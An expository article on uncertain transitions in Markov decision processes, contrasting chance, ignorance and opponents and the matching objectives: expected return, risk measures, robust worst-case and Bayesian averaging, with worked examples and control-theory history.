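# Chance, Ignorance and Opponents: Three Kinds of Uncertain Transitions and the Robustness Objective Each Calls For

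## What makes the next state uncertain: chance, ignorance or an opponent

Sequential decision-making is the study of how an agent should act when each action changes the situation it faces next. The agent may be a firm that orders stock every week, a drone that adjusts its thrust many times a second, or a doctor who revises a treatment as the patient responds. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it largely to manage inventories.

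An MDP consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions (what the agent can do in them), rewards (numbers that score each step) and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Either kind can be randomised.

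To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, uses the discounted return. For a policy π and a kernel P the score is

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\gamma^{3}r_3+\dots\right].$$

The sum inside the brackets is the return of one run. It adds up the rewards from each step (r₀, r₁ and so on), each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Each reward depends on the state, the action and the next state. Because the run is random, so is its return, and R is the mean return. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1. One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after any given step, so with γ = 0.9 the process has a one-in-ten chance of ending each time.

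When the agent knows the kernel, there is always an optimal policy of the simplest kind, one that is stationary and never randomises. Much of what follows concerns how that result fails when the agent does not know the kernel, or when someone else influences it. Throughout, the agent sees its current state correctly but is uncertain where an action will lead. Researchers use partially observable MDPs when the agent is uncertain about its current state, as a robot with a fogged camera would be.

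### Three sources of doubt

Chance, or aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), is the randomness that remains when the agent knows the kernel exactly. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on agents that learn from their own experience, illustrates it with Tetris. Someone who knew every line of the program still could not predict which shape falls next. Gusts of wind on a drone are similar. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) supposes that an engineer can build a probability model of the wind from weather data. The model gives only the odds of a gust in the next second.

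Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is not knowing which kernel is the true one. Lu and colleagues distinguish it from chance with the example of an agent that faces several coins, each possibly biased, and picks one to toss on every turn. Enough tosses of one coin will reveal its bias and so remove the ignorance, but the next toss stays as unpredictable as the bias makes it. Lu and colleagues also borrow terms from a 1963 paper by the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann. Experiments can establish the probabilities in a roulette lottery, while the odds in a horse lottery express somebody's beliefs.

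The drone in Badings and colleagues' paper also involves ignorance, because the engineer knows only that its mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, not how likely each value is. An unmeasured friction coefficient is another example. The distance a wheeled robot will slide when it brakes on an unfamiliar floor is unknown, but the coefficient has one definite value, and each skid is evidence of it. In the control literature, this kind of ignorance is also called parametric uncertainty, and chance is also called internal uncertainty.

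An opponent is a real agent with its own aims, who influences the transitions and can respond to the policy. In a race, for example, when a driver pulls out to overtake, whether the gap is still there a second later depends partly on the driver ahead, who wants to keep his place and can see the other car in his mirror. Lloyd Shapley formalized this situation in 1953 as a stochastic game, in which the probabilities of the next state depend on both players' actions.

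A real opponent is easy to confuse with the imaginary adversary that appears throughout the literature on worst cases. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes an adversary called nature that picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set to minimise the agent's reward. This adversary is a way of doing a calculation. The minimisation finds the worst probabilities in the set whether or not anyone chose them, and nobody is choosing the drone's weight to make it crash. The algebra can be the same for an imaginary minimiser and a real rival, which is convenient for proofs but makes them easy to misread.

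### Three tests

The usual way to separate ignorance from chance is to ask whether more data would shrink the uncertainty. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that in an MDP the agent's knowledge of the kernel improves as it collects experience, while the variation from one run to the next persists even with perfect knowledge. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly defines the aleatoric part as whatever differs each time an experiment is repeated, and the epistemic part as what longer training on more varied data can reduce, though researchers dispute how cleanly the two can be separated in practice. The test is harder to apply to an opponent. Recordings of a rival driver's last fifty laps are informative as long as he keeps driving the same way, but he has a reason to change once someone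 starts to exploit them.

One test is whether the kernel stays the same on every visit to a state. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) gives the standard definitions. Under static uncertainty, nature selects the unknown probabilities once and for all. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature selects them afresh each time the process visits a state. The drone's mass is static unless it burns fuel or drops a parcel, so what the agent learns about it in the first minute still holds ten minutes later. Chance alone does not change the probabilities. A fair die gives different numbers on different throws, but the probability of each number stays one in six. Even redrawing the kernel at each step adds only chance if the draws are independent and come from a distribution that the agent knows, because the agent can average the possible kernels into one and plan with that. Redrawing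 matters when the agent does not know the distribution, or when the distribution shifts.

Kernels differ in whether they respond to the policy. Friction and gusts do not depend on how the robot drives, but the rival driver reacts to it. A kernel is reactive, rather than fixed or merely redrawn, if someone chooses it at each step in response to what has happened. Grand-Clément distinguishes an adversary who must commit before seeing the current state, one who sees the state but commits before the agent's action, and one who sees both. Suilen and colleagues warn that authors often leave the timing of the adversary's choice implicit, although it can change both the best policy and its return.

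Real problems rarely pass the tests as cleanly as these examples. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* treats wind as pure chance, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) combines chance with ignorance in its model of the wind on a drone. Small random disturbances follow a bell curve, which is chance. The wind's speed, direction, turbulence and gustiness follow a separate distribution, for which weather records and forecasts supply a single best estimate, called the nominal model. The pilot is ignorant of the true distribution, which differs from this estimate and changes during the flight. The paper handles this by letting nature choose the distribution adversarially at each step from all those within a set distance of the nominal one. No real opponent controls the wind, but a reader could not tell that from the equations alone and would have to ask what the adversary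 stands for.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) combines the layers in a different order. A drone again flies in weather with unknown parameters, such as wind strength and direction, and these are drawn at random from a distribution that is also unknown. For a drone already in the air, the parameters are a matter of ignorance, which it can try to reduce. For someone planning next month's flights, they are closer to chance, with odds that can be learned only from experience of many different days. So the classification depends on who is deciding and over what period, as well as on the wind.

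### A hidden switch

A small example, adapted from Grand-Clément's notes, shows how much the source of uncertainty matters. In the start state, the agent presses a left or a right button. One button leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 as the agent leaves it, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives 0. From either state, the agent returns to the start and presses again, forever. A hidden switch determines which button leads to the good state. The discount factor is 0.9.

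The agent is at the start at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and any reward arrives one step later. An agent that could see the switch would always reach the good state and earn

$$\gamma+\gamma^{3}+\gamma^{5}+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^{2}}=\frac{0.9}{0.19}\approx 4.74.$$

That is the ceiling. Now let x be the probability that the agent presses left, and p the probability that the switch favours left. On that visit the agent reaches the good state with probability

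$$xp+(1-x)(1-p).$$

If this probability is the same number q on every visit, the expected return is 4.74 times q. The four cases below differ only in where p comes from.

**A coin sets the switch.** Before every press, someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, so p = 1/2. With this value, x drops out of the expression, and the probability of success is 1/2 whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has an expected return of 0.5 × 4.74 ≈ 2.37. More data would not help, because the agent already knows p and there is nothing else to learn.

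**The switch is stuck.** It has been in one position all along, and the agent does not know which. The agent can press a random button on the first visit and see where it leads. Reaching the good state shows that the button was right, and reaching the bad state shows that the other one is. From the second visit onward the agent never misses. Its expected return is half a reward on the first visit and a full reward on all later ones:

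$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^{2}}{1-\gamma^{2}}\right)=0.9\,(0.5+4.263)\approx 4.29.$$

The agent gets this figure whichever way the switch is stuck. No policy can guarantee more. Averaged over the two positions, any first press succeeds half the time, and nothing beats full success after that, so 4.29 is the highest possible average; the worse of two positions can never lie above their average. The policy that earns it is history-dependent, and it has to be. A stationary policy must press left with the same probability on every visit, and the most that any of them can guarantee is 2.37, by tossing a coin for ever. (All this relies on a switch with two positions and nothing in between.)

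**An opponent sets the switch before the agent presses.** The opponent knows the agent's policy, including its probabilities, and can reset the switch at every visit, but only before seeing which button the agent presses. The opponent makes right the good button if x is above 1/2 and left the good button if x is below 1/2. The agent therefore succeeds with probability min{x, 1 − x}, which is largest at x = 1/2, and the result is again 2.37. Memory does not help, because the switch's position on the last visit does not constrain its current position.

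**An opponent sets the switch after the agent presses a button.** If the agent presses left, the opponent makes right the good button, and vice versa. Randomising doesn't help, because the opponent has already seen which button the agent pressed. The agent always reaches the bad state, so its return is 0 under every policy.

The coin and the opponent who commits first both yield an expected return of 2.37. Any policy achieves this against the coin, but only a fresh fifty-fifty choice on each visit achieves it against the opponent. The table gives the expected return of three simple policies in all four cases, assuming the worse position for the stuck switch and the most damaging play by the opponents.

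| Policy | Coin | Stuck switch | Opponent commits first | Opponent moves second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 2.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random button on every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 |
| Random button once, then the one found to be good | 2.37 | 4.29 | 0.45 | 0 |

The learning policy earns 4.29 against a stuck switch, the most any policy can earn, but only 0.45 against an opponent who commits first. It wins half a reward on the first visit, worth 0.9 × 0.5, and nothing afterwards, because the opponent can then predict its presses and exploit the same behavior that works against the stuck switch.

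An agent on its first visit cannot tell which of these columns describes its situation. Suppose it presses a random button and reaches the good state. That outcome had probability 1/2 under the coin, with a stuck switch, and against an opponent who commits first, however cleverly the opponent chose. One transition therefore cannot distinguish these three cases, though it does rule out an opponent who moves second. The cases differ in what happens on later visits, so the agent needs some view of those visits before it can decide whether it can learn anything from the first result.

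Each source of uncertainty has a natural objective. When transitions are random and the kernel is known, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected return. When the kernel is unknown but the agent can assign probabilities to the candidates, it maximises the Bayesian average, which is the mean return over that belief, and the belief changes with experience. When it can't assign such probabilities, it maximises the worst-case return over an uncertainty set, the set of kernels against which one wants protection. Against an opponent, the objective is the value of the game, which is the highest return the agent can secure when the other side plays as well as it can.

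The pairing is a convention that designers can depart from. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) points out that if random noise has known bounds, a designer may ignore its probabilities and guard against every value within them, which may suit a safety requirement but can be far more conservative. The worst-case objective usually covers ignorance alone. Rigter observes that it still takes the mean return within each candidate kernel, so it does not account for how widely single runs vary around that mean.

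With the stuck switch, the Bayesian average and the worst case are both 4.29 because the agent considers the two positions equally likely. They differ when the agent thinks one position is more likely. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that left is the good button. The Bayesian policy presses left first and learns from the result, for an average of 0.9 × (0.8 + 4.263) ≈ 4.56. If right is the good button after all, that policy misses the first reward and earns 3.84, whereas an agent that tossed a coin for its first press would still average 4.29.

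## The case for averaging over known chance

Suppose a biased coin sets the hidden switch before every press, and the agent knows left is the good button 80 per cent of the time. As with the fair coin, the agent has nothing to learn, and the usual objective is the expected return. One advantage of this objective is that the best policy is simple and a computer can find it. Another is that if the agent repeats the task often enough, its average return will be close to the expected return.

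### The Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the highest expected return the agent can get from state s. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

For each action a, the sum takes every possible next state s′, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of being there, and weights the result by its probability. The agent picks the action with the largest sum. In the switch example, the good state is worth 1 + 0.9v(start) and the bad state is worth 0.9v(start), so pressing left gives

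$$v(\text{start})=0.9\left[0.8+0.9\,v(\text{start})\right]=0.72+0.81\,v(\text{start}),$$

and hence v(start) = 0.72/0.19 ≈ 3.79.

A larger problem has one such equation for every state. A computer can solve them by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to bring the error below 1 per cent of its original size.

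Grand-Clément also proves that no policy that uses memory can beat the solution. In any state, such a policy can only pick some mixture of the available actions, and a mixture is worth no more than the best action in it. Under the kernel, an action's possible outcomes and their probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the state, so the same argument applies at every later step. The agent should therefore press left every time. If it matched its presses to the odds, choosing left on 80 per cent of visits, it would succeed only 68 per cent of the time and earn 3.22.

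### A sure 10 or a gamble

Now give the agent a choice between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. The gamble has the higher mean:

$$0.95\times 12+0.05\times(-20)=10.4.$$

An advantage of 0.4 may look too small to justify the risk of a single gamble, but over many independent gambles the average payment approaches 10.4. The chance of being behind an agent that took the sure 10 every time is 23 per cent after 100 gambles, about 4 per cent after 1,000, and less than one in a million after 10,000.

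A rule that compares only worst outcomes would never take this gamble. The worst outcome is −20 when the loss has a 5 per cent chance, and it is still −20 when the chance is one in a million. Raising the prize from 12 to 12,000 doesn't change the rule's verdict either. In the switch example the rule cannot even choose a button, because either one may lead to the bad state, and it treats a button that works 80 per cent of the time like one that works 20 per cent of the time. (Robust MDPs, which take the worst case over kernels rather than outcomes, avoid this particular problem.)

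### When the mean is not enough

The argument from repetition is weak when there is only one run. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that has the best result for most patients but harms a minority. Even if a hospital that treats thousands may see the average result, each patient gets only one outcome and may reasonably prefer a treatment with a slightly worse average and less risk.

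Ruin is a harder case, because a large enough loss stops the repetition that was supposed to make the average relevant. Suppose the −20 is a crash that also puts the robot out of action for good. With γ = 0.9, taking the sure 10 at every step is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Gambling at every step is worth

$$v=0.95\,(12+0.9v)+0.05\,(-20),\qquad v=\frac{10.4}{0.145}\approx 71.7.$$

The expected return now favours the sure payment by a wide margin. Defenders of the mean can fairly say that the fault lay in the original model, not the objective, because the model left out the loss from being unable to continue. The Bellman equation includes that loss once the crash is modelled as a separate state.

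This defence works only for harms that someone can put on the same scale as the rewards. A designer who wants a car to avoid fatal crashes could give them a huge negative reward. Rigter warns that adjusting rewards like this is difficult, can produce irrational behaviour, and makes it hard to tell what the algorithm is optimising. A safety limit is often clearer. The designer can maximise the mean while capping the probability of a crash at, say, 1 per cent, which rules out the gamble without anyone having to assign a reward to the crash.

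### Three ways to score the bad outcomes

The other option is to keep the known probabilities and replace the mean with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. This measure has to be chosen carefully. For example, subtracting the variance from the mean ranks a sure 10 (score 10) above an even chance of 10 or 20 (score 15 − 25 = −10), although the second option is never worse.

The quantile at level α, known in finance as value at risk, is the smallest value x for which the probability of a return of x or less is at least α. At the 10 per cent level the gamble's quantile is 12, because the loss has only a 5 per cent chance. It would still be 12 if the loss were 2,000. Combining gambles can also reverse how they compare with a sure amount. One gamble's quantile of 12 beats a sure 10, but three independent gambles have a 14 per cent chance of at least one loss, so the 10 per cent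 quantile of their total is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4, much worse than a sure 30.

CVaR at level α is the mean over the worst fraction α of cases. The worst 10 per cent of the gamble consists of the 5 per cent chance of −20 and an equal amount of probability from the wins, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{0.05\times(-20)+0.05\times 12}{0.1}=-4.$$

CVaR equals the mean at a level of 100 per cent and approaches the worst outcome as the level falls towards zero. The gamble has a higher CVaR than the sure 10 only at levels above 80 per cent. CVaR can also be read as the worst-case mean over reweighted probabilities.

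The entropic risk measure uses an exponential to magnify bad outcomes. For a return X and a positive parameter θ it is

$$\text{ERM}_\theta(X)=-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta X}\right].$$

The gamble scores 10.13 with θ = 0.01, slightly above the sure payment, but only 4.22 with θ = 0.1. The right θ depends on the units, so an agent that switches from dollars to cents must divide θ by 100 to keep the same preferences.

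| Score | Sure 10 | Gamble, loss has a 5% chance | Gamble, loss has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.4 | 12.00 |
| 10% quantile | 10 | 12 | 12.00 |
| 10% CVaR | 10 | −4 | 12.00 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 10 | 4.22 | 12.00 |
| Worst outcome | 10 | −20 | −20 |

When the loss is that rare, the gamble ranks below the sure 10 only if it is judged by its worst outcome alone. An agent can therefore be very cautious about the 5 per cent gamble and still accept this one.

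A designer who optimizes CVaR can still take the mean into account. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and gives an algorithm that finds the one among them with the highest mean.

### Risk over a whole run

An agent that maximizes the mean can ignore what it has already earned, but one that maximizes CVaR on the whole return can't. Suppose a run begins with a payment of 0 or 30, each with probability 1/2, and the agent then chooses between the same sure 10 and the same gamble. There is no discounting, and the objective is the mean return over the worst half of runs.

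| Rule for the second step | Mean of the worst half of runs |
|---|---|
| Always take the sure 10 | 10 |
| Always gamble | 10.3 |
| Gamble only after 30 | 10 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 10.4 |

The best rule takes the risk after a start of 0 and the sure 10 after a start of 30. A run that starts with 0 will be in the worst half whatever happens next, so the agent can simply maximise the mean. After a start of 30, the sure 10 keeps the run out of the worst half, while a loss would put it there. The agent faces the same choice with the same consequences in both cases, and only the past payment differs. No rule that ignores the past can score above 10.3, even if it chooses at random.

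One remedy is to add the running total to the state, so that the policy needs no separate memory, but this makes the problem larger. Entropic risk doesn't require tracking the total. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past earnings multiply the value of every option by the same factor and don't change how the options rank.

Applying CVaR afresh at each step also removes the need for memory, but it changes the objective. At the second step, the worst half of the gamble averages 8.8, so the agent takes the sure 10 after either start. An agent that planned to gamble after a 0 would therefore abandon that plan if it recalculated this way after receiving the 0. Researchers call CVaR on the whole return time-inconsistent for this reason.

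Rigter compares the two methods on a chain with two random steps and four equally likely final costs. The two highest costs are 4 and 2, so the worst half of runs has an average cost of 3. The step-by-step method assumes the worse half of the transitions at both steps, so it gives a cost of 4. It therefore guards against a run in which every step goes badly, which has a probability of 1/4 here and becomes much rarer in longer runs. The resulting policy is consistent over time, but it can be far more conservative, and its score is harder to interpret.

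### Optimal for the wrong model

None of these measures protects against a mistaken kernel. The gamble's mean is 12 − 32p, where p is the probability of the loss, and this falls below 10 once p exceeds 6.25 per cent. An agent that believes p is 5 per cent when it is actually 7 per cent will wrongly choose the gamble. CVaR depends on the same belief, and its value falls from −4 to −20 if p is actually 10 per cent. At 7 per cent the agent loses only 0.24 per gamble on average, but control engineers learned in the 1970s that small errors in a model can cause large losses.

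The dominant theory at the time was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes that the system has linear dynamics, that the cost is quadratic in the state and the control effort, and that the noise is Gaussian with known intensity. The optimal controller minimises the expected cost. Unlike the agent in an MDP, it cannot observe the state directly, so it uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate.

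Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, report that the theory gave disappointing results when engineers tried it on realistic problems. In one simulation, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. They attribute the problem to neglect of the stability margin, which is the amount by which the real system can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable. For controllers that see the whole state, however, theorists had proved by 1975 that the response to each control input could be half what the model assumed, or any amount larger, without causing instability.

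In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) concluded that no such guarantee holds once the controller needs a Kalman filter.

His counterexample has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and one control, u:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+\nu.$$

The dots denote rates of change, w is a disturbance of intensity σ, and the controller sees only y, which is x₁ plus measurement noise ν of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The controller assumes that m, the strength with which the control acts, is exactly 1. The optimal controller multiplies its estimate of x₁ + x₂ by −f and corrects that estimate with a filter gain d, where

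$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Doyle worked out when the combined system is stable for other values of m. Two necessary conditions are

$$1+(1-m)\,df>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad d+f-4+2(m-1)\,df>0.$$

The first condition fails as soon as m reaches 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, an actuator 5.6 per cent stronger than the model assumes is enough to make the system unstable. With q = σ = 9,600, both gains equal 100, and an actuator only 0.01 per cent too strong is enough. By the second condition, one that is 1 per cent too weak also causes instability. The state and the cost then grow without bound, even though the controller is optimal for m = 1. Larger values of q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small.

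The filter is essential to this result. If the controller could see both variables, the same feedback gain of 100 would keep the system stable for every m above 0.02. The filter predicts the effect of the controller's own actions using m = 1, and the feedback then acts on those predictions. The example shows that optimality alone guarantees nothing about nearby models, though it doesn't show that every policy with the best average is fragile, or even that every LQG controller is. Doyle concluded that engineers must test the margin of each design. He also noted that engineers often assumed more noise, or put less weight on control effort, hoping to make the design less sensitive, but in his example both changes reduce the margin.

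### The reply from control theory

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed a different objective. The usual theory assumed a disturbance with one known power spectrum, the distribution of its strength across frequencies. He pointed out that engineers often know only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for instance, it may be any of many narrow-band signals between 20 Hz and 20 kHz. He likewise treated the system as any member of a ball of possible systems around a nominal one. This approach became H-infinity control.

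Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, set the two objectives side by side. Let T(ω) be the factor by which the controlled system amplifies a disturbance of frequency ω. For one disturbance and one output, the two measures are

$$\|T\|_2=\left(\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|T(\omega)|^2\,d\omega\right)^{1/2},\qquad \|T\|_\infty=\sup_\omega|T(\omega)|.$$

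LQG control minimises the total squared amplification over all frequencies, while H-infinity control limits the amplification at the worst frequency. Doyle and colleagues compare the H-infinity problem to a game in which one player chooses the disturbance to make the output large and the other chooses the control to keep it small, although the disturbance may simply come from the sea or the wind.

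Peak amplification matters for model error because such an error acts like a disturbance that the system itself generates. If the actuator has strength m, the system receives the intended control u plus an extra signal, (m − 1)u. The controller responds to the extra signal, the actuator distorts that response, and the cycle repeats. The signal dies away if the total amplification around this loop is below 1 at every frequency. Keeping the peak amplification from the extra signal to u below 10 is therefore enough to tolerate a 10 per cent error in either direction. In Doyle's example with both gains at 100, that peak is at least 10,000, which is why an error of one part in 10,000 makes the system unstable.

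An H-infinity guarantee covers only errors up to the size the designer chose, and the method gives the worst frequency full weight however rarely it occurs, much as a comparison of worst outcomes gives full weight to the −20. The designer can adjust how strongly the method guards against the worst case. Doyle and colleagues look for controllers that keep the peak below a chosen bound, and as that bound grows without limit, their central solution approaches the LQG controller.

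## The case for averaging over a belief about an unknown model

H-infinity control guards against every model error up to a chosen size. The Bayesian average instead weights each candidate kernel by the probability the agent gives it. In the earlier gamble, which pays 12 or loses 20, suppose the agent thinks the chance of losing is equally likely to be 5 or 7 per cent. The gamble is worth 10.4 in the first case and 9.76 in the second. The average is 10.08, so the agent prefers the gamble to a sure 10.

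The agent would get the same figure by averaging the two probabilities first and planning with a 6 per cent chance of loss. This shortcut always works for a single choice, but it can fail badly over many steps, because the true kernel stays the same and the agent can learn about it.

### Savage's argument

The statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gives the best-known answer to the objection that the chance of losing is a fixed fact, so it makes no sense to say that it has a 50 per cent probability of being 7 per cent. Savage derived probabilities from choices. He supposed that an agent can rank every act open to it, where an act assigns a consequence to each way the world might be, and he listed conditions that a sensible ranking should meet. The most famous is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequence unless some event happens, their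 ranking must not depend on what that shared consequence is. If two braking policies do equally well on dry floors, for instance, the choice between them should depend only on how they compare on wet ones.

Savage proved that an agent whose rankings meet all his conditions chooses as if it had a probability for every way the world might be and a utility for every consequence, and maximised expected utility. When the kernel is unknown, the ways the world might be include the candidate kernels. So an agent that doesn't choose as if it had probabilities for them must break at least one of the conditions.

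The argument is about consistency and doesn't require beliefs to be accurate. Two engineers can both satisfy the conditions of Savage's theorem even if one is nearly certain that a floor is slippery and the other is nearly certain that it isn't.

Averaging also avoids the time-inconsistency that affects CVaR on the whole return. The return the agent expects today, averaged over its belief, equals the average of what it will expect tomorrow after updating that belief, so a plan that is best at the start is still best later.

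### Learning by counting

Suppose a wheeled robot brakes on an unfamiliar floor. It can stop short of a mark, stop on it or slide past it, with unknown probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The usual way to express a belief about such probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives every possible triple a density proportional to

$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,p_2^{\alpha_2-1}\,p_3^{\alpha_3-1}.$$

The positive numbers α₁, α₂ and α₃ work like counts of past outcomes. In the prior, which is the belief before any data, all three are 1, so every triple has the same density.

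Now the robot brakes and slides past the mark. Under any given triple, this outcome had probability p₃. Bayes' rule multiplies the density of each triple by that probability, which raises the exponent of p₃ by one, so the update only adds 1 to α₃. The posterior, the belief after the data, is therefore also a Dirichlet distribution. To predict the probability of each outcome on the next try, the robot divides that outcome's count by the sum of all the counts.

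Of ten attempts, one stopped short, six stopped on the mark and three slid past. Adding these to starting counts of 1 each gives 2, 7 and 4, so the predicted probabilities are 15, 54 and 31 per cent. If the robot had started with counts of 10 each, the same data would give 28, 40 and 33 per cent. Larger starting counts mean a stronger prior, but enough data will outweigh either one.

An agent in an MDP keeps a set of counts like this for every pair of state and action. If braking works much the same everywhere, the agent can use one set for all states. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) reports that sharing counts this way reduced the number of steps its algorithm needed in a test where movement followed the same rules in every state.

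### The belief as part of the state

The counts tell the agent what to expect from its next action, and the next result will change the counts. A good plan has to allow for both. The Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Michael Duff set out in 2002, does this by treating the belief as part of the state. Write b for the belief, P_b for the probabilities it predicts, and b′ for the belief after one more transition. The Bellman equation becomes

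$$v(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P_b(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s',b')\right].$$

The agent can calculate P_b and b′ in this equation from its counts, so the problem is again an ordinary MDP with a known kernel, but a much larger one. Its best policy depends only on s and b. In terms of the original state s, this policy is history-dependent, because the counts summarise what has happened so far.

A courier's choice of route shows how the equation accounts for the value of learning. For each delivery, she can take a familiar route, which has a 52 per cent chance of getting the parcel there on time, or a new one with an unknown on-time probability X. She considers every value of X from 0 to 1 equally likely, so her counts both start at 1. Each on-time delivery earns a reward of 1.

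For a single delivery the familiar route is better, 0.52 against 0.50. Suppose there are two deliveries and γ = 0.9. If the new route works the first time, her counts become 2 and 1, its predicted success rises to 2/3, and she uses it again. If it fails, she goes back to the familiar route. Trying the new route first is worth

$$0.5+0.9\left(\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times 0.52\right)\approx 1.03,$$

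while taking the familiar route twice is worth 0.99. She gives up 0.02 on the first delivery in exchange for information that is worth more than that on the second. The equation contains no special reward for curiosity. With deliveries continuing for ever, the new route would be worth trying even if the familiar one succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

A courier who planned with the average kernel would compare the same two values, 0.50 and 0.52, at every delivery, so she would never try the new route or find out whether it was better.

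### An unknown chance of survival

Planning with the average kernel gives the wrong answer even when there is only one action. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-state example. A machine yields a reward of 1 at every step it begins in working order. After each step it survives with probability X, and otherwise it breaks permanently and yields nothing more. X is uniform on [0, 1]. The paper uses γ = 1/2 for its figures, but γ = 0.9 makes the differences easier to see.

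**X is fixed.** The machine has one value of X throughout its life. For a given X, the expected return is 1 + γX + γ²X² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γX). Averaging over all values of X gives

$$\int_0^1\frac{dx}{1-\gamma x}=\frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}=\frac{2.303}{0.9}\approx 2.56.$$

**X is redrawn at each step.** The machine now gets a fresh, independent X every time, so its chance of surviving any step is just the average, 1/2. Its value satisfies

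$$v=1+0.9\times\tfrac12\,v,\qquad v=\frac{1}{0.55}\approx 1.82.$$

In the worst case, X is 0. The machine pays once and breaks, so the return is 1, whether nature sets X once or at every step.

An agent that replaces its belief with the average kernel values the machine at 1.82, when its value with a fixed X is 2.56. The agent would therefore wrongly sell it for 2.2. The difference comes from long runs. If X is redrawn at each step, the machine survives ten steps with probability (1/2)¹⁰, about 0.1 per cent. With a fixed X, the probability is the average of X¹⁰, which is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

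Counting gives the same number. The first survival has probability 1/2. The counts are then 2 and 1, so the next survival has probability 2/3, then 3/4, and so on, and the first ten probabilities multiply to 1/11. Each survival is evidence that the machine is durable, unless X is redrawn.

The average kernel can err toward optimism as well as caution. Suppose the machine has a fault that costs 1 at every step, and X is the unknown probability that the fault persists. The average kernel predicts a cost of 1.82, while the correct average is 2.56.

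### When training leaves something hidden

The same mistake can arise when nobody has written down a belief. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns a policy by trial and error, often in a limited set of training environments, and then has to act in new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) ask in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* which policy would be best in the new environments.

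Ghosh and colleagues start from all the MDPs that are consistent with the training data, weighted by the posterior. They treat each test run as if one MDP were drawn from this distribution and kept fixed until the run ends. The agent sees its current state but not which MDP it is in, so the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP) in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment. They call it the epistemic POMDP, and prove that a policy's return in it equals its expected return at test time, provided the true environment is drawn from the prior.

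They illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in every zoo, or it can read a map. After enough training it reads the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so map reading is the best policy in all of them. But if it reads only 90 per cent of new maps correctly, peeking is better in a new zoo, and ordinary training will have taught it the wrong policy. Each map shows where the otters are, but a robot that can't read it knows no more about where they are than a robot with no map.

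They also ran an experiment in which the agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent then guesses again, up to 20 times. They trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 pictures. Because each picture has one correct label, DQN learned to always give the same answer to the same picture. If its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the run ended. Two variants did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked down its list of labels by elimination.

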